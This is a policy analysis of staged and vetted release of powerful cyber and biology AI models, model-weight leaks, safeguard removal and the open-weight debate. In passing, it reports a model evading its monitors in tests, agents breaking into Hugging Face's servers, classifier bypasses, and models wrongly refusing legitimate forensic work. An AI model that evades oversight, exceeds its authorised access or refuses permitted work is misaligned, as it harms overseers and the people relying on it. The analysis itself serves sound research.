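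OpenAI said it staged the release of GPT-5.6 at the request of the US government. On 26 June it began a limited preview of the three models in the series for a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it said the government knew. The government approved customers one by one, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI said it would keep testing the models with its partners during the preview, but it objected to such a process becoming the norm, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users. General release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here*, 2026).

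OpenAI also runs a standing programme for cyber defenders. It started offering specialised models through Trusted Access for Cyber in April. Dataconomy (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to distribute them more broadly than Anthropic, whose programme then had about 50 organisations. In August OpenAI split access into two parts under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the filters that normally screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specially for security research, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the controls on both: identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal declarations. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password less useful.

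In the same post, OpenAI reported how often each model completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the public GPT-5.6 models, completed 1.5% of them. Its rate rose only to 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, because OpenAI had removed the filters around the model but not the model's own training to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available in the Red tier, completed 95.0%.

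GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level in the company's own safety framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. A limited set of organisations in Daybreak got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The staged release still annoyed people, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised.

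OpenAI held back the strongest cyber functions for longer. It reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and promised to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, but gave no date (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the version for Daybreak customers allowed common defensive tasks in the meantime.

OpenAI also monitors Astra more closely. Whenever an outside customer's session involves tools, an automated system checks the model's reasoning and actions and can block unauthorised actions. This system mainly guards against misbehaviour by the model itself, while separate classifiers and later reviews look for malicious users. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher-risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concedes that Astra sometimes evaded its monitors in tests that instructed it to do so.

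The public got the full GPT-2 model after nine months. In 2026, most users wait days or weeks, but the version they get lacks the model's most dangerous abilities, and nobody has promised them those abilities later. In cybersecurity, staged release has partly become a permanent division between vetted users and everyone else.

### What defenders found and fixed

Anthropic reported on 2 June that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within eight weeks of the launch. This is the best evidence that a restricted period can give defenders an advantage they would otherwise lack. But the figure counts flaws found, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying flaws, reporting them to the software's maintainers, and patching them.

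Defenders have limited time to fix these flaws. In the same post, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of similar ability within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027) and warned that some might release them without safeguards. An attacker with such a model could rediscover flaws that defenders had found but not yet fixed. The useful figure would be the share of those 10,000 flaws gone from users' software by then, which also depends on how quickly users install updates.

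OpenAI's figures have the same gap between discovery and repair. Its staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Google fixed the serious one that they reported. They also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, any of which could give an attacker greater control of a computer, and several in a database and a mobile operating system. When OpenAI published these numbers in August, it was still working with others to disclose and repair the flaws.

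A good argument for starting with a few large organisations is that most people can benefit without using the model themselves. If the maker of an operating system finds and patches a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. Two hundred well-chosen partners could in principle protect hundreds of millions of people. The argument is weaker for software that nobody is paid to maintain, where finding more flaws may only add to the backlog of unfixed ones. Anthropic says it is talking with third parties about how to get more open-source code reviewed and patched.

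Evidence about attackers is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved Fable or Mythos models, and it was a case of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another's outputs. In the other cases, attackers used the ordinary Claude models. This is consistent with the restrictions working, but the public could use Fable 5 for only part of that period, and Anthropic can report only what it detects.

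### Biological questions for the public and for researchers

The division between public and vetted users also matters in biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, built a test around it. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 prompts, written by 15 specialists with doctorates and checked in three rounds. The specialists sorted them into three sets:

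- 249 prompts ask for the most hazardous information, which a model should refuse to give anyone.
- 149 concern research that could be misused. A model should refuse the general public but answer verified researchers who have controlled access.
- 144 cover harmless biology, including some topics close to the boundary, and a model should always answer them.

SecureBio tested the prompts on 52 models from ten developers. On the first two sets together, refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. A few advanced closed models refused the most, while every open-weight model refused less than half. On the harmless set, almost every model answered almost every prompt, and the lowest score was 75%. The harmless questions that strict models wrongly refused were usually close to a dangerous subject.

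These results suggest that developers can keep a public model fairly strict without making it useless for biology. For example, while SecureBio was finishing its paper, Google added refusals at the API level, and the refusal rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% with no loss on the harmless set. Refusal rates for GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell over the same three months. A government or customer that relied on a single test before release would have missed these changes.

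BioTIER measures the public tier better than the vetted one. Because SecureBio scores the first two sets together, a high score shows that a model refuses unverified users, but not whether its developer gives verified researchers access. SecureBio has also not yet tested how well the refusals hold up against deliberate attempts to bypass them. It estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones in capability, so open-weight substitutes for a strict model soon become available.

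Anthropic says that working scientists have asked such questions. Its misuse report, which appeared on 10 September according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), includes five cases of research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and stressed that it does not accuse the scientists of intending harm.

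In the first case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute planned to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at escaping immunity. Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. In the second case, a researcher spent weeks on plans to adapt avian influenza to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models block this subject, so the researcher used only Anthropic's weakest class of models, and the company judged the models' help to be mostly clerical.

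The classifiers did not stop the other three. One customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The application focused on weakening a virus, which is legitimate work, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. In the last two cases, researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes. Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and it let this work through by design.

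Anthropic concludes from these cases that a classifier cannot both permit beneficial research and prevent harm, because it can't reliably detect an expert's intent. The company now thinks programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. Anthropic sells such a programme, but the evidence supports at least its claim about classifiers, since the toxin research looked much the same whether the purpose was to make a painkiller or a poison.

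The second half is less certain, because vetting is weak against insiders. The scientists in these cases had real posts, some on state-funded programmes, and they might well have passed an ordinary check if they had applied from a country Anthropic serves.

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that hosting made the discovery possible. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse.

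### Borrowed accounts and imperfect safeguards

Banning an account does not keep its owner out for long. After Anthropic shut down the platform in the chikungunya case, the operator returned within days under new identities. It also rerouted its service's biological requests to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic's detection and refusals both worked here, but the scientists could use those other models instead.

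Thieves can also use the credentials of a legitimate customer. Anthropic describes a group of extortionists who stole AI access keys from their victims' software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The case involved ordinary Claude models, but a stolen key to a restricted model would be worth more. This explains why OpenAI requires hardware keys for individual Daybreak accounts. Access could also leak through each new partner. Since June, security companies have been able to build OpenAI's vetted models into products for their own customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI then has to rely partly on those companies to notice customers who should not have access.

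The public versions rely on imperfect safeguards. Within three days of Fable 5's launch, the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around the model's classifiers and have it identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code that demonstrated an exploit. The government then ordered restrictions that led Anthropic to suspend both new models for all users until the end of the month.

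The nine weeks with Mythos Preview had probably done little to reveal such a weakness. The partners had used a restricted model for security work, whereas the public received a model with new classifiers meant to prevent that work. Anthropic could learn a lot from the partners' experience about what the model could do, but not much about how well the public safeguards would hold up.

Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. It is now drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would rate such bypasses by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attacker needs to use them, and how easily others could find them. The Amazon finding would score low on the first of these criteria.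 Anthropic was assessing its own product, though it reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and also thought them very strong.

The fix, a new classifier, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that a bypass would be more likely to reach something harmless than something dangerous. Blocking more of these requests makes the public model safer and pushes more legitimate security work into the vetted tier.

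OpenAI's figures for Astra show similar limits. In tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, the model itself refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of getting past the model, someone who made eight would have about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and other filters back up the model's refusals, but this estimate shows why the host needs to detect repeated attempts and act on the account.

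### Defenders without access

Stricter safeguards also stop people trying to protect themselves. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates from the leading models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face wanted to analyze what the intruders had left, a normal step in investigating an attack. According to CBS News, advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, blocked this work because their safeguards wrongly flagged it as an attempted attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

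The safeguards hindered the victim, Hugging Face, more than the intruder. OpenAI has since concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, which implies that the intruding agents were running without them. Hugging Face was using other companies' commercial models with the safeguards on.

A programme for trusted users could solve this problem if the victim had joined before the attack. An organisation that applies on the day of a break-in may have to wait for an identity check while the evidence goes stale. It would probably also need the right tier, since Daybreak Blue differs only slightly from the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol on advanced requests. Most possible victims are not in any programme. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had room for about 200 in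 June, or one in a thousand if 200,000 need them.

Giving large software makers access first does little to help other companies investigate break-ins. A company can install a patch that someone else wrote, but it usually has to investigate a break-in on its own servers, with its own logs and under time pressure. Developers could prepare by approving incident-response firms in advance, since one firm can work for many victims, or by keeping staff on call to grant temporary access. Until they do, an organisation outside the programmes has good reason to keep a capable open-weight model on its own computers.

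## Model weights once copies exist

An organisation that keeps an open-weight model on its own computers can use it in an emergency without anyone's permission, but an attacker with the same file doesn't need permission either. A developer has no control over copies on other people's computers, whether it published the weights, an approved user passed them on or someone stole them.

### Why publication cannot be undone

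A model's weights are an ordinary computer file. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes and one with 65 billion takes up 130. On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, the first takes about 20 minutes to download and the second about three hours. Each copy works as well as the original, costs almost nothing to make, and can itself be copied. A developer who regrets a release can delete its own upload and ask websites to remove others, but it can't find everyone who already has the file.

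A copy of the weights can run offline, so the developer can no longer see requests, close accounts or enforce updates. Classifiers like those around Claude Fable 5 are separate programs, so someone running the weights can leave them out. The refusals the model learned in training are part of the weights and come with the copy, but the holder can change the weights.

Hardware is still an obstacle for the largest models. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people would have to rent computers to run one. The rental company could check its customers, though it would not normally see what they run.

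A model can become more useful to an attacker after its weights are published, as computers get cheaper and people find better ways to fine-tune it or connect it to other software. The developer has to anticipate such discoveries before publishing the weights.

### One leak among many recipients

Gated download is meant to avoid this problem by giving the weights only to approved people. If each of N recipients independently has a probability p of letting a copy out, whether on purpose, through carelessness or because someone hacks them, then all of them keep the weights private with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

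| Recipients | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the file (p = 0.1%), a leak becomes more likely than not once the developer has approved about 700 people. To approve ten times as many people at the same overall risk, the developer needs p to be about ten times lower.

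The formula assumes that copies leak independently, which is a strong assumption because colleagues often share a server, and one break-in may expose several copies at once. When leaks cluster, the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives for the same average p. If 1,000 recipients work in 100 laboratories and each laboratory keeps a single shared copy, the number of copies to protect is closer to 100.

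Other simplifications make the formula underestimate the risk. The risk continues for as long as people keep the file. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking it per year, the chance of at least one leak among 100 recipients within five years is 39%. A developer with 1,000 applicants will probably also check each one less carefully than a developer with 100, which would raise p as N grows. Nobody has good data on p, so the formula is more useful for comparing release plans than for predicting a leak.

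The formula also shows why a vetting mistake is more serious with a download than with hosted access. A single malicious recipient can post the weights online, where everyone the developer refused can get them.

### Leaked and stolen weights

In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for it, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later, someone leaked the weights by posting a link to them on the forum 4chan. Meta continued to approve applicants and asked some websites to take copies down, but others kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

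The leak did not lead to any known disaster. As with GPT-2, the model may have been too weak to help much with serious harm, so the case is weak evidence about what a leak of a 2026 model would do. It is better evidence about gated downloads, since Meta's application process kept the weights from the public for only about a week.

A developer that doesn't share its model weights still has to protect them from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels, each of which should usually stop a certain class of attacker.

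| Security level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough budget of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for an easy opportunity | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's cyber agency in a standard operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable agencies in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

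To reach the higher levels, a developer has to keep fewer copies, give fewer employees access to them and restrict what data can leave the computers that hold them. Large files take longer to steal, so if a model takes up a terabyte and an intruder can send out only a megabyte per second without setting off an alarm, the theft takes more than eleven days, which gives the developer time to notice.

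When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had adopted security measures, including limits on outgoing data, against criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. It did not claim to protect against sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. This protection is roughly RAND's level 3, with a weaker promise about insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends level 2 for models that could significantly help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

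Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025 and that most risk management remains voluntary. A framework describes what a company intends to do, and outsiders can seldom check whether the company succeeds. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a state that had stolen a model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

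### What happens to safeguards after download

In 2026, Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, tested several open-weight models with her colleagues. She said in a RAND interview that the models were quite comparable in capability to frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She gave no cost figure, but judged that many capable actors could obtain such a model and stop it from refusing requests.

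Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one, because a single person with the necessary skill can remove the safeguards and share the result with everyone else. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face listed under a common term for models altered to stop refusing requests. That count probably includes many small models and several versions of the same model.

Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on tasks in offensive cybersecurity and potentially dangerous biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity test on it. SaferAI judged that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind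 Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on such tasks.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) gave a slightly more favourable account. It found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits but blocked some sensitive biological questions, though fewer than the American models it was compared with. The two results are compatible, since the evaluators set different tasks and a model may refuse a direct question but help with a larger piece of work. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 might resist manipulation through prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models. This matters mainly for people who use the model through someone else's service because, as CAISI notes, anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust they are.

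These results also weaken the case for strict safeguards on closed models, since people can download a permissive substitute, as SecureBio points out. These safeguards still protect against users who do not know about the substitute or lack the skill to run it, and against misuse that needs abilities only the closed model has.

### Safeguards that resist tampering

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that still work after someone alters a model's weights. They usually measure success by fine-tuning the model on dangerous material and counting the training steps before the unwanted ability returns. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* concludes that safeguards are improving on this measure but the barriers to defeating them are still very low.

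Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes 2025 experiments by O'Brien and colleagues in which some unlearning methods worked well on the model as released but stopped working after tampering. Such a safeguard could pass a developer's own tests and fail soon after the model is released.

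Leaving hazardous material out of the training data is more durable, because the model never learns it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on language models in which restoring the missing abilities took up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens (pieces of text).

Even 10,000 steps, which process 305 million tokens, may cost an attacker only a few hundred dollars in computing. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 6 × (7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (3.05 × 10<sup>8</sup>), or 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. This is about a thirtieth of the upper estimate for RoseTTAFold, whose training cost around $10,000, and the dollar figure assumes the same prices. A model ten times larger would cost about ten times as much. Finding hundreds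 of millions of tokens of suitable text on a dangerous subject may be harder than paying for the computing.

The attacker may not need to restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them effectively when given a document containing the answers. Many models can now search the web and read what they find. A model that understands the subject might search better and notice more mistakes, as human experts do, but *Open Technical Problems* reports that nobody has tested this directly in large models.

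Fine-tuning has also required some engineering skill, which has kept many people from attempting it. *Tamper resistance is a moving target* argues that this barrier is fragile, because AI companies are trying to build agents that can do AI research. Someone with a capable agent could have it do much of the engineering. The safeguard would then make fine-tuning more expensive, but getting past it wouldn't take much expertise.

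A safeguard has to withstand the most skilled person who wants to defeat it and is willing to publish the result. Raising the cost of defeating it from $10 to $1,000 would deter most individuals, but a single enthusiast willing to pay could still allow the file to spread. The higher cost would help more against someone who needed a custom version and wanted to keep it secret.

Researchers continue to propose new defences, including one in *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) that developers can add to a finished model. Guerra doubts that anyone will achieve full tamper resistance, but points out that closed models can be tampered with too. She wants obstacles along the whole path to an attack, so that defence does not depend on the model alone.

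### The July 2026 letter and the replies

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the release alarmed Silicon Valley. The Trump administration was considering measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies that it accused of distilling American models.

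Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories when it appeared (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026), 77 three days later (PPC Land, *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, 2026) and 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI.

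The signatories accept that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose prohibition for three main reasons:

- **Access.** Businesses, universities and public bodies can adapt an advanced model without paying to train one or depending on a single supplier.
- **Defence.** Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.
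- **Transparency.** Many outside researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, while a closed model may fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

Anthropic replied on 27 July in a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He denied ever advocating a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories about access and competition. He also thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since those likely to misuse a model are rarely legitimate American businesses. He disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, as well as tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation.

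Both sides have money at stake, so their arguments need to be judged on their merits. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Microsoft rents out computers, while Anthropic sells access to closed models.

Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in after closed models blocked the work, which is a good example for the signatories' claim about defence. It shows that an open model can help a victim when closed models don't, but not that publication helps defenders more than attackers overall, because attackers can download the same file on the same day. A programme like Project Glasswing at least gives defenders a head start.

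Some evidence suggests that attackers gain less from open models than people feared. In July, American and British government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of them. The best closed models, tested with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3's strong general results therefore did not carry over to the most dangerous kind of hacking. This finding covers only one model, and the next could do better. CAISI, the American institute, had already judged GLM-5.2 to be as good at cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

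The claim about transparency relies on an analogy with open-source software. When a programmer finds a flaw in open code, she can usually see its cause and write a fix, and users install the fix because the flaw puts them at risk. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way. And if the problem is that a model helps people make weapons, the users who want that help have no wish to install a fix. Openness does help research, because scientists need the weights to study tampering and test defences against it. They can apply what they learn to later models, but not to copies already in circulation.

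Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. This is his best argument against assuming that openness favours defenders. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first of these vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, but producing and distributing enough for the world took much longer. An epidemic can spread in weeks, so he is probably right that defence would be slower than attack once an outbreak had begun.

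Amodei has less support for the claim that a model could make the attack quick. Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step in a long process, after which the attacker still has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. RAND (2026), announcing a strategy against AI-enabled biological attacks, lists nine measures that could interrupt this process, including safeguards for open models and checks on customers who buy biological materials. Amodei is writing about future models, so the obstacles Guerra describes do not refute him, but he has not shown that any current open model removes them.

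Other writers who worry about biological misuse also do not call for a general ban. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* sets out policy options that would follow standardised tests of dangerous capabilities, and expresses the hope that better safeguards will make them unnecessary. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* gives a rough guess that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Its author still thinks the benefits would be larger, mostly because such models would reduce the later risk of people losing control of AI. The author calls both the deaths and the benefits uncertain, and would not actively campaign for release. A reader who accepts the estimate of deaths but doubts that open models make a loss of control less likely could reach the opposite conclusion.

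Pre-release testing is the most promising compromise because it would restrict individual models based on what they can do. Tests of an open-weight model have to cover what an attacker could turn it into by removing its safeguards, training it further on dangerous material, and giving it access to search and other tools. Developers rarely test this thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four standards for evaluating open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

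A developer also has to decide what test result would justify withholding the weights. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes how Meta compared its model with similar open models before release. It found that the model performed no better than they did on chemical and biological tests, and concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. This reasoning is sound if the developer applies it strictly, since a model no better than what people already have gives an attacker little extra help. It fails if developers allow small increases, because ten successive releases, each 5% more capable than the last, would raise capability by 63%, even though each step would look small. The comparison also lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone else.

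Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. The Chinese lab Z.ai has at least delayed a release voluntarily. In August 2026, it announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It planned to use that time to test the model and strengthen its safety controls. If it missed a problem, it could fix it in later versions and on its own hosted service, but not in the copies that people had downloaded.

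## Biological design tools in practice: mostly open, and quickly reproduced

A two-week delay like the one Z.ai announced would be unusual for a biological design tool. Most research groups publish a paper with a link to the code and sometimes to the weights, which people can usually download without giving a name. Some groups also run a website where anyone can paste in a protein sequence and get a prediction.

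Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's catalogue, about 58% come with the code needed to run them, 46% with their training data, 28% with their training code and 23% with their weights. Only 3.8% are available solely through an API, the arrangement that gives a host the most control.

The low figure for weights makes access look more controlled than it is, because anyone with the code and data can retrain most of these models cheaply. A group may also have left out the weights without being worried about misuse, since uploading and maintaining them takes work that publishing a paper may not require.

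Open models and data also make it easier to build new tools, including substitutes for restricted ones. About one in five models in the catalogue (253) is a fine-tuned version of an earlier one, and 58 of these start from ESM-2, a family of protein language models that Meta released openly in 2022. Much of the training data is also public. The Protein Data Bank, a free archive of protein structures, supplied data for 159 of the 1,009 models whose training data Epoch AI could identify.

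### What the Global Risk Index measured

The most quoted figures on dangerous biological tools come from the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, which Webster, Moulange and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe published in September 2025. They searched for tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogen properties, and found 1,107 tools from 76 countries. Zakaria's 2026 presentation of the project's methods, *Global Risk Index*, gives a total of 1,131.

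RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* selected 57 state-of-the-art tools for closer assessment. It rated each tool on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then used the combined score to sort the tools into three groups. Thirteen tools were Red, meaning high concern, and 15 were Amber, meaning they should be reviewed case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

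Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that 82.5% of the 57 tools in the index had at least one open-source component, and that the assessors found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility.

Writers often quote these percentages without saying what they are shares of. The table lists them with figures from two Epoch AI surveys of safeguards. Where a source gives no counts, they are calculated from the percentages.

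| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 13 tools rated Red | 57 state-of-the-art tools in the index |
| 61.5% | 8 tools that are fully open source | The 13 Red tools |
| 82.5% | 47 tools with at least one open component | The same 57 tools |
| Under 3% | At most 11 models with any safeguard | More than 360 models in the 2025 survey |
| 3.2% | About 38 models with a documented safeguard | 1,196 models in the 2026 survey |
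| 1.4% | About 17 models with a documented safeguard | The models in the 2026 survey that are not frontier language models |

The 23% can't be applied to all 1,107 tools, because the team picked the 57 for being at the forefront of their categories. The remaining thousand or so are probably less capable on average, and nobody has scored them. The 61.5% represents eight of only 13 tools, and it would have fallen to 54% if the assessors had classed one of the eight as partly open.

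Availability counts towards the composite score, so an open tool is more likely to be rated Red than a restricted tool with the same abilities. The Red group would therefore contain many open tools even if developers were careful with their most dangerous work. The 61.5% figure fairly describes the tools that most need attention now, but it doesn't measure how developers treat dangerous tools in general.

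The lack of correlation between capability and accessibility is better evidence on that question. If developers generally held back the tools with the most worrying abilities, accessibility should fall as capability rises, and the assessors did not find this. But with only 57 tools, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the assessment could have missed a slight tendency towards caution.

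Even the 57 leading tools came from 24 countries, according to Zakaria, so a rule in one country would not cover most of the field. Most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and Chan and colleagues report that developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. A list of tools to restrict would therefore soon be out of date.

Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the 57 tools. They take this to be a deliberate precaution, since a ranked list of dangerous open software would help people seeking to cause harm. Withholding the names also prevents outside scientists from checking the ratings. RAND is now building an observatory to rate new tools as they appear, and plans a similar compromise, with summaries for the public and detailed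 assessments for trusted government audiences.

### How few tools have safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues says that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards. It cites a 2025 survey for Epoch AI by Villalobos and Atanasov, reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, which gives the figure as fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. The survey prioritized recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact. It defined safeguards generously, counting risk evaluations and access controls as well as data filtering and refusals.

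Epoch AI's newer survey covers about three times as many models, of which 3.2% have safeguards, about the same share as in the earlier survey. Frontier language models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 raise that share, since they account for more than half of the models with safeguards. About 95% of frontier language models have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the rest.

Epoch AI's percentages imply that about 17 biology-specific models in the catalogue had a documented safeguard. Around 11 had safety techniques applied after training, 6 were trained on filtered data, and one had its requests or outputs filtered during use (a model can have more than one safeguard). Filtering during use requires a host, which few of these tools have.

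The true figures may be somewhat higher. Epoch AI used a language model to extract the details from the papers, and its staff then checked every entry that reported a safeguard. This would catch safeguards that the model had wrongly reported, but not all of those it had missed. Developers may also take precautions that they don't describe in a paper. However, the survey did not assess whether any of the safeguards work.

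A low percentage is also less alarming than it sounds, because many of these tools, such as programs that predict whether a drug candidate will dissolve, have no obvious dangerous use and don't need safeguards. The important figure is the share of dangerous tools that have safeguards. Calculating it would require matching the index's Red list with Epoch AI's records of safeguards. Neither list is public, but Epoch AI shares its records on request with researchers who have a legitimate interest, so the calculation is at least possible.

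In Villalobos and Atanasov's data, the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. They name ESM3 and AlphaFold 3 as examples. AlphaFold 3 has become the best test of how long a restriction on a biological design tool lasts.

### AlphaFold 3 and its imitators

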